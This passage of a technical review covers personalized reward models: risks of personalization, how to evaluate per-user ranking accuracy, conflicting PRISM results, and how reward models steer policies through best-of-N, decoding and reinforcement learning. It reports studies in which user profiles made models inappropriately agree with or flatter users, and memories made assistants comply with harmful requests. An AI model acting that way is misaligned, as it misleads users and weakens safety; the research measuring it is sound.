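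In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied eight simulated PersonalLLM users, one of whom agreed with the majority on only 33% of response pairs. A single reward model for all users failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model for that user succeeded.

But separate reward models did worse on other tasks. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned it on one user's comparisons at a time. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Performance fell when the comparisons came from the two synthetic datasets, where users disagreed most, and changed little when they came from Reddit summaries. The test measured how the reward models ranked existing answers, not what a policy would write. Fine-tuning on narrow data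 can weaken a model's other abilities, so personalization may not explain the whole decline.

**Flattery.** For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US college students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Adding a profile drawn from a student's conversations increased the share of answers that didn't suggest the student had done anything wrong. The increase was 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but there was no significant change for GPT 5.1. Giving the first three models the conversations themselves had much smaller effects (2 to 12 points), so the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may have mattered more than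 the information in it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. It counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or pushback. Putting the matching user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 points.

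These two studies put information about users in the prompt, so they are most relevant to written descriptions of preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at training. In three datasets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. On false moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model could therefore learn flattery from one dataset and not from another.

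Preferences that sound harmless can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small model with an automated judge whose instructions favored either supportiveness or its opposite. The supportive version agreed inappropriately 6 points more often. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause this, so the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

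**Isolation from other views.** There is less evidence on this risk. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's past conversations. The conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's politics only when the model could infer those politics correctly, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. Someone who wants explanations from their own perspective may count this as a success. The study did not measure whether students' opinions narrowed. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a personalized reward model, warns that training on a user's past feedback may reinforce their biases and amplify extreme preferences.

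*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that remember earlier conversations. Harmless memories made the assistants more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. Safety declined most in systems that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract memories.

These results support shared limits but not a general ban on personalization, because the amount of harm varies so much between models and memory designs. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a safety model that filters everyone's outputs. A filter is stricter than a safety score added to the reward. If a user's reward favors an unsafe answer by 5 points and the safety score subtracts 3, the unsafe answer still ranks higher, whereas a filter would remove it before ranking. The system can then add restrictions for one person's sensitivities, such as those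 *SafeCRS* describes, without loosening restrictions for anyone else.

A safety filter won't stop flattery, because telling someone they were right in a quarrel is rarely dangerous. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest leaving out the user's profile, or summarizing it differently, when a task may require the model to correct the user.

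## Measuring how well a reward model ranks answers for each person

A personalized reward model is worth building only if it predicts people's choices better than a global one, which researchers usually check with ranking accuracy. Yet two papers that tested LoRe on PRISM reported accuracies more than 14 points apart, one well above a global reward model's accuracy and the other well below it. The result depends on which pairs the researchers use, how they average the scores and what they compare the model with.

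### From held-out users to a score

A test of how well a method serves new people has five steps:

1. Set some users aside. Their comparisons play no part in training or in decisions such as the number of components, which researchers should make with a separate group of validation users.
2. Divide each held-out user's comparisons into a support set and a query set. Each conversation should go entirely into one set, because pairs from the same conversation share a subject and often a response. Putting the earlier conversations in the support set also matches real use.
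3. Infer the user vector, weights or written description from the support set alone.
4. Measure ranking accuracy on the query set, counting a tie as half right.
5. Average the results within each user, then average across users.

The last step matters when some people supply far more comparisons than others. Suppose one user has 910 query pairs and nine others have ten each. The model ranks 80% of the first user's pairs correctly and 50% of everyone else's, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy over all 1,000 pairs is 77.3%, but its average across users is 53%. *PerSPL* (2026) uses both calculations in one table. For Chatbot Arena, it pools all the pairs for VPL and PAL but averages across users for the other methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

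An average across users can still hide a group that the model serves badly. In the brief-or-detailed example, a global reward model averages 60% accuracy but gets every pair wrong for 40% of users. Researchers should therefore report how accuracy varies between users and what it is for the worst-served group.

Small query sets make this variation look larger than it is. If a model is 65% accurate for everyone and each user has four query pairs, about 13% of users will score 25% or less by chance. Averaging the scores of the lowest-scoring tenth of users would make even this model look unfair. It is sounder to define the groups of users in advance, or to use half of each user's query pairs to identify the worst-served users and the other half to measure the model's accuracy for them.

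### How precise the score is

If a model ranks 70% of 139 independent pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{139}},$$

or 62% to 78%. Narrowing the margin to two points either way would take about 2,000 pairs.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs they rank differently matter. Suppose model A ranks 97 of the 139 pairs correctly, model B ranks 90 correctly, and they differ on 27 pairs. Then A is right on 17 of those 27 and B on 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 25% of the time, so A's five-point lead is weak evidence.

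These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but one person's choices resemble one another. With several pairs per user, researchers can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's pairs together. A small number of users limits precision no matter how many comparisons each one makes. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 20 people has a margin of error of about 2 points even with unlimited pairs. Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same people.

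A small test can also be unrepresentative. For their main PRISM results, Rezk and colleagues used one pair from each of 139 users, because measuring policy accuracy was resource-intensive. Their global reward model scored 77.9% on these pairs but 64.5% on the full test set. A random sample of 139 pairs would rarely produce a gap that large. All nine reward models scored higher on the small set, by 3 to 13 points, so its pairs were probably easier than average.

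### What to compare the score with

The most important baseline is a well-tuned global reward model with the same base model and training data. Rezk and colleagues show how much its design matters. On the full PRISM test set, their global model that computes the reward from a response's last token scored 64.5%, while one that averages a reward over all the tokens scored 59.2%. PAL, PReF and VPL scored between 60.3% and 62.7%, so all three would have looked successful if compared only with the weaker global model.

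Personalized baselines also need equal treatment. Lee and colleagues included seen users' support comparisons in every baseline's training data so that their method would not have an advantage. In *PerSPL*, most methods use features from a recent reward model, while VPL and PAL keep the much older GPT-2 and OPT-350M. A low score for VPL or PAL there may be due more to the base model than to the method.

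A second check is to give the trained model another user's history. Suppose a global model scores 61%, and a personalized model scores 65% with each user's own history and 64% with someone else's. Only one point of the four-point improvement depends on having the right history. The rest may come from the personalized model's extra parameters or from a better training procedure.

This check is less sensitive when most people want the same thing. If 90% of users share one set of preferences and 10% share another, a history picked at random for a user will come from someone of the same type 82% of the time. Researchers can instead use histories from people known to disagree with the user, or reverse the choices in the user's support set.

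Giving a reward model a user's history does not ensure that it ranks answers better for that user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) found that VPL, with a base model of half a billion parameters, scored 50.2% on UltraFeedback-P with two user types and 50.1% on PersonalLLM, about the same as guessing. Other papers report over 86% for VPL on PersonalLLM, so the setup evidently has a large effect.

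The third comparison is with the highest accuracy any reward model could achieve. People sometimes contradict their own earlier choices, and no reward model can reliably predict a random choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days, but a reward model's accuracy could still exceed 68%.

If people depart from a settled preference one time in five on every pair, they repeat 68% of their choices, and a perfect reward model would predict 80% of them. Alternatively, people might always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would again repeat 68% of choices (36% plus half of 64%), but a perfect model would now score only 68%. In general, if s is the share of choices that people repeat and their errors are independent, the ceiling lies between

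$$s \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

The estimate of s is uncertain. With 75 repeated comparisons, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, without accounting for the added uncertainty from having only ten participants. A ceiling also applies only to the kind of pairs that people judged twice, so the 68% may not hold for PRISM.

Removing close calls raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where participants had called one response much better. When asked again, participants made the same choice 74% of the time, which puts the highest possible accuracy between 74% and 85%. However, the test no longer covers mild preferences.

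Some test sets have an accuracy ceiling near 100%, such as those that use simulated users who never make mistakes. Another example is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where a language model given each user's criteria chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time.

### Test pairs and what they isolate

A global reward model can score well without any information about the user if the responses differ in general quality. For example, if all users prefer the same response in 80% of test pairs and split evenly on the rest, a global model can reach 90% accuracy. A personalized model that is 20 points more accurate on the disputed pairs would then lead by only four points overall. Pairs that users agree on probably reduced VPL's lead on UltraFeedback-P in this way.

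A model can also score well by using length or topic, without learning what each person prefers. If people chose the longer response in 65% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one is 65% accurate. On Pets, where the texts describe different animals, a global model did much better on the whole test set than on the pairs users disagreed on. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), which has easy, medium and hard levels, also tests each model without the user's persona to show how well it does from the text alone.

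PersonalRewardBench, from Ryan and colleagues, tries to remove the pairs that don't depend on taste. It applies three filters to Chatbot Arena and PRISM:

- It keeps users with at least five comparisons, which removes more than 10,000 Arena users.
- GPT-4o-mini removes conversations where reasonable people would not disagree about the answer, such as those with a single correct solution. Its decisions matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
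- Five language models judge each remaining pair in both orders. The benchmark drops the pair if all of them agree, since one response may be plainly worse or the user may have clicked the wrong one.

For PRISM, it also drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10 points out of 100. This leaves 1,338 pairs from 131 Arena users and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users. It reserves half of the users for testing. The earliest 70% of each test user's data is available for adaptation, and the latest 30% is the query set.

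The 16,705 pairs in the PRISM part provide less independent evidence than 16,705 separate comparisons would, because they come from 3,897 conversations. Participants often rated several responses at once, and four responses produce six pairs.

PersonalRewardBench is a demanding test of whether a user's history helps a reward model rank answers for that user, but it doesn't completely separate taste from quality. Its filters don't remove everything that people agree on, since Ryan and colleagues' global reward model still ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. Disagreement among five language models is also only a rough sign that people would disagree.

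*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) controls the pairs more tightly. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then four prompts, each making a different response the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Automatic checks confirm that the answers to mathematics and coding tasks are correct.

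With this design, learning a global preference doesn't help a reward model. Each response is the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three, so a reward model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. Researchers can apply the same idea to real users by including each disputed pair twice, once with a user who chose the first response and once with a user who chose the second.

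Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. It put the right response first among the four 49.2% of the time, just below the highest rate of 49.3%. If the three comparisons needed to put a response first were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give a rate of only 34%, so a model's mistakes tend to fall on the same prompts. The best model on pairs was also sensitive to wording, ranking the four responses identically for all three phrasings of a prompt in only 58% of cases.

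RMGAP tests whether a reward model can apply a preference that the prompt makes clear, not whether it can infer one from past choices. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the results may differ for human writing.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures general quality without reference to individual users. Its 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, cover six areas. In five of them (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The sixth, called Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these prompts, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gaps among the right answers.

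Four reward models appear in both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, right response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 42.1% |

All four do much worse on RMGAP than on RewardBench 2, even though guessing gets about 25% on both RMGAP and most of RewardBench 2. A model that can recognize a good answer evidently can't always recognize which good answer suits a request. A personalized reward model needs both abilities, so developers should also run RewardBench 2 with several user vectors. If the score falls, personalization has made the model worse at judging correctness or safety.

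A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which qualities a reward model can detect. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on a reward model's internal representations to predict six qualities, such as harmlessness and verbosity. For one model with 2 billion parameters, the classifier was 90.9% accurate on complexity but only 54.5% on harmlessness, which has two possible labels. It helps to check this before fitting user weights to frozen representations, because the weights can't use a quality that the representations don't capture.

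### Why results on PRISM conflict

Five studies report accuracies for new PRISM users:

| Study | Base model | Global reward model | Personalized methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Frozen Skywork reward model | 61.0% | LoRe 71.0%, PAL 59.0%, VPL 58.2% |
| Rezk and colleagues, full test set | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 64.5% | PAL 62.5%, VPL 60.3%, LoRe 56.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2% | VRF 61.6%, LoRe 59.7% |
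| Ryan and colleagues, filtered pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | VPL 58.2%, PAL 54.2% |
| *P-GenRM*, filtered pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | PAL 56.7% |

The global model's accuracy is similar throughout, and VPL and PAL score below it wherever they appear. LoRe, by contrast, beat the global model by 10 points in its original paper but trailed it by 8 points in Rezk and colleagues' tests and by half a point in Lee and colleagues'. The 10-point and 8-point gaps are too large to be explained by the random choice of test pairs.

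**Training method.** Rezk and colleagues also tested a version of LoRe that alternates between updating the components and updating the users' weights. It scored 60.3%, which reduces the deficit from 8 points to 4. This is a fairer figure than 56.5% because, they note, the original LoRe code uses this version for more complex datasets.

Bose and colleagues started from Skywork, a reward model that had already learned from many other comparisons. Rezk and colleagues trained a smaller language model without this earlier training, so they left out a term that keeps LoRe close to its starting reward model. LoRe may need a good starting point to find useful components from sparse data, but Skywork predicted new users' choices in PRISM with only 57.3% accuracy before further training.

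Bose and colleagues trained on about 2,500 comparisons, while Rezk and colleagues trained on roughly 27,000 from 1,232 users. The extra data may have helped Rezk and colleagues' global model, but it should have helped LoRe too. One study had 643 test users and the other had 139. Bose and colleagues averaged their results over 20 random splits, so an unusually favorable split can't explain LoRe's lead.

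Bose and colleagues searched for the best number of components. For PRISM, Rezk and colleagues list fixed numbers, 8 for LoRe and 20 for the alternating version, and they carried over most other settings from Reddit TLDR. Better tuning might have raised LoRe's score.

Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's public code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results, which they attribute to a problem in how the code prepares the dataset. If they are right, LoRe's reported lead on PRISM may be partly or wholly an error. Later studies that prepare the data the same way could have the same problem. *One Adapts to Any*, for example, filters and divides PRISM in almost the same way, so its results need the same check.

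The 71.0% result is therefore not reliable evidence that LoRe works for new PRISM users until someone reproduces it with corrected data. The later results don't show that LoRe's design is at fault, because neither study used the original base model. A direct test would train LoRe and a global model on the same Skywork features, tune both equally, and compare them on the same pairs from the same new users.

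## How a reward model guides a policy, and why accuracy does not settle the result

Ranking accuracy counts every test pair equally and doesn't measure how far apart the two responses' scores are. But best-of-N sampling depends on which response scores highest, and reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between scores. Reward-guided decoding uses scores for unfinished text, which ordinary accuracy tests don't include. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore lead the same policy to very different answers.

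### Best-of-N needs the highest score to be right

Best-of-N sampling shows the user only the response that the reward model scores highest among the policy's N responses. Misranking the others relative to each other does no harm, but overrating a single poor response can put it first, so that the user sees it instead of a better one.

Suppose that 2% of a policy's outputs are bad, and that the reward model scores them above all the others but otherwise makes no mistakes. Two randomly drawn outputs include exactly one bad response 3.9% of the time, so the model's ranking accuracy is about 96%. However, the chance that at least one of N samples is bad is

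$$1-0.98^N,$$

which is 8% for 4 samples, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64. A bad response wins whenever it appears. With 16 samples, the user gets a bad answer 28% of the time, compared with 2% if the system simply returned the policy's first response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. They also derive a limit for any method that selects from a policy's samples. It depends on the reward model's mean squared error on those samples, ε², and on a coverage coefficient C, which is high when the policy rarely writes the responses an ideal policy would. If the ideal policy always gives one particular response and the actual policy writes it 1% of the time, C is 100. In the worst case, the true reward falls short of the ideal by at least

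$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125, or two and a half times the typical error.

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that limits how far the chosen response can depart from what the policy usually writes. In their tests on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new rule's accuracy did not fall.

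Coverage matters for personalization too. If a policy writes brief answers 1% of the time, 16 samples include a brief one only 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, a user who wants brevity gets a detailed answer, however good the reward model is.

### Reward-guided decoding needs sensible scores for unfinished text

Reward-guided decoding needs a reward for every candidate next token, so the reward model has to score partial responses. Most reward models are trained only on complete ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give arbitrary scores to partial responses. The training loss contains no term for them, so two reward models can give the same score to every complete response while scoring every partial response differently. Accuracy in ranking complete responses is therefore no evidence that a reward model can guide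 decoding.

To fix this, the paper also trains on openings, which it makes by cutting both responses in a comparison to the same length, for every length. An opening's score then reflects how likely it is to lead to a response that people choose. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores an opening by the best complete response that could follow it, and proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no opening scores higher than one that can lead to the best response.

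These two approaches can disagree. Suppose one opening leads to a response worth 10 a tenth of the time and a response worth 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The second opening wins 90% of comparisons, but the first can lead to a better response. Choosing the first is better only if the later steps find that response.

### Reinforcement learning needs the policy's own outputs to score differently

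In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this with the updated policy. Algorithms of this kind, such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, are called policy-gradient methods.

Developers still train this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts, using a public Skywork reward model and a length penalty. Its developers chose this over direct preference optimization (DPO) so that the reward would apply to the policy's own outputs instead of a fixed dataset.

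The simplest policy to analyze has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible response. A higher logit means a higher probability. If π(y) is the probability of response y and r̄ is the policy's average reward, the first training step changes the logit of y in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Now take three responses of rising true quality, each with a probability of one third, and two reward models:

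| | Worst | Middle | Best | Pairs ranked correctly | First change to the best response's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rewards | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.0033 |
| Wide rewards | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 |

The wide rewards put the worst response above the middle one, but they favor the best response 60 times more strongly than the narrow rewards do.

### Low reward variance slows learning

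*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* turns this observation into a general result about reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the responses a policy would write to a prompt. In the example, reward variance is about 0.00007 for the narrow rewards and 0.19 for the wide ones.

The first theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This time grows at least as fast as

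$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, whatever the model's accuracy.

A second theorem shows that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a high reward to one good response and can misrank all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, it may rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy quickly learns the good response if it already writes that response often enough.

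According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a brief answer and a detailed answer are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the brief answer and another only to the detailed one. A policy that almost never writes the brief answer learns very slowly from the first reward model, because nearly all its outputs get the same score. A policy that almost never writes the detailed answer learns very slowly from the second for the same reason.

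These theorems assume exact calculations and very small training steps, and the last two also assume a separate logit for every response. The researchers therefore tested the idea on real language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained other reward models on its judgments. These models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, a version of Pythia-2.8B. The researchers also compressed the gaps in the true reward without changing its rankings:

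| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward can overtake the imperfect models, whose benefits level off sooner and may reverse.

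Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. With only six models, the artificially compressed reward strongly influences the negative correlations, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

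Another experiment compared four public reward models on several policies, and the best one varied from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. Variance therefore can't replace accuracy as the only test of a reward model.

### How far rescaling helps

Multiplying the narrow rewards by 60 gives 30, 30.6 and 31.2. The ranking is still correct, and the first step now favors the best response as strongly as it does with the wide rewards, so rescaling solves the problem in this example.

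Rescaling the rewards is less effective in real training, which estimates each step from a limited number of sampled responses. When the reward variance is low, chance can dominate these estimates, and rescaling amplifies the chance variation along with the useful differences. Rescaling didn't change the results in the paper's preliminary experiments. The researchers had already put all the reward models on a common scale, so the differences in variance reflected how well each model separated this policy's outputs.

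The effect of the rewards' scale also depends on other parts of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that the Adam optimizer largely cancels a constant factor in the rewards. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplying the rewards by 60 has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the penalty by 60.

GRPO normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the example, this would reduce the wide rewards' advantage from a factor of 60 to about 1.13. But rescaling doesn't make the narrow gaps more reliable. If the three responses were equally good and those gaps came from random error, GRPO would enlarge the error just as much.

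### Some reward errors are harmless or helpful

Ranking accuracy treats every reversed pair as an equal mistake. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that in reinforcement learning the effect of an error depends on how likely the response is and how its reward compares with the policy's average:

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to write it |
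| A common bad response gets a middling reward, above the policy's average | Harmful, because learning may stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong reward, but one below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common, mediocre response gets a low reward | Can be helpful |

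To illustrate the last case, suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and poor ones otherwise, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the mediocre response's logit initially grows 26 times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it more often. The policy may end up writing the mediocre response nearly every time, and it then learns very slowly because it rarely writes anything else.

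If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, that response's logit falls slightly while the best response's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time when the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats the responses as unrelated. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may also make the best one more likely, so the mediocre response doesn't necessarily slow training.

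The guarantee for rare responses also has limits. It covers only responses below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. Best-of-N has no such guarantee, because drawing more samples makes a rare, overrated response more likely to appear.

Giving partial credit can also stall learning. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

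This may matter for factorized rewards, because a weighted sum gives partial credit. If a user wants brief, formal answers and formality is already easy for the policy to produce, training could result in long, formal answers. An all-or-nothing reward isn't always better, because a policy that never satisfies both requirements gets nothing to learn from.

### One policy for many users, and the cost per user

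Reinforcement learning doesn't require a separate policy for each user. In their robot experiments with VPL, Poddar and colleagues trained one policy that takes the user vector as an extra input. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[r(x,y,z)\big].$$

During training, the system samples a user vector z, the policy writes responses for that user, and the reward model scores them using the same vector. For a new user, the system infers a vector and runs the policy with it, without further training.

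Such a policy needs rewards on comparable scales across users (see the discussion of VPL's encoder). It also needs reward variance for each kind of user. If the rewards for some users barely differ across the policy's outputs, those users contribute little to the updates, and the policy may learn mainly from everyone else.

The following comparison assumes that an answer has 500 tokens, that the system already has the user vector, and that reward-guided decoding considers 20 candidates for each token:

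| Method | Training for each new user | Tokens the policy writes per answer | Tokens the reward model processes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each user | A reinforcement learning run | 500 | 0 |
| One policy with a user vector | None | 500 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | None | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Reward-guided decoding | None | 500 | 10,000 |

The last figure depends on the reward model storing its earlier calculations. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) achieves this with a model that reads only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its representation of the earlier text. Without the stored calculations, the reward model would reread the whole response for every candidate, processing about 2.5 million tokens in this example.

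Best-of-N can generate its samples in parallel, while reward-guided decoding must run the reward model before choosing each token. A factorized reward can reduce the computation best-of-N needs when many users ask the same question. The system generates and scores one set of responses, then combines the component scores with each user's weights to choose a response for that user.

A policy with a user vector takes the least compute to run for many users, but developers have to retrain it if they correct the reward model. Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding can use the corrected model immediately.

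### How well accuracy predicts the resulting policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, later published at the ICLR 2025 conference, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality directly. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the choices for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers then measured

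$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward when using the reward model}}{\text{gain in true reward when using the true reward directly}}.$$

If using a reward model raises the true reward from 1 to 2, and using the true reward directly would raise it to 3, the reward model provides 50% of the possible gain.

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and a weaker 0.61 for PPO, which changes the policy more. But reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

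The choice of test responses also affected the correlation, but taking them from the policy that developers plan to improve did not always make accuracy most informative. Doing so gave the highest rank correlation of the five test sets for PPO (0.65), though the lead was small, and the lowest for best-of-N (0.64).

The quality of the test responses mattered more. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the chosen response was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor. It best predicted PPO results when the chosen response was among the best and the rejected one was middling. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy toward better responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

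Test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will receive. When best-of-N was choosing answers to math problems, the reward model's accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the result, while accuracy on other kinds of prompts had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error had almost no relation to the result, so well-calibrated probabilities, such as those of variational reward factorization on PRISM, don't show that a reward model will guide a policy well.

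Malik and colleagues found a stronger relationship for best-of-N. They had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt from several standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

The results for PPO were different. The researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement.

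Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. This advice is relevant to personalization, where researchers often add user weights to an existing reward model unrelated to the policy.

These studies disagree about how much accuracy matters partly because they compared different sets of reward models. Wen and colleagues varied only the share of reversed choices, which directly affects accuracy. The reward variance experiments included a perfectly accurate model whose rewards were deliberately compressed. A correlation found in one set of reward models may not hold in another.

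### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (OpenAI, 2022) measured overoptimization systematically. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on that model's choices, then used them for best-of-N sampling and PPO.

The smaller models' own scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The true reward followed

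$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.35 for 16 samples. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true reward would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

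Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. No individual user will supply that many, which is another reason to learn most of a personalized reward from other people's comparisons. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, but the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

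Random error explains only part of the effect. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, half of any increase in its score is an increase in true reward. At 65% accuracy, about a fifth is. The true reward would never fall, however far optimization went, so a decline requires other kinds of error, such as the overrated 2% in the best-of-N example.

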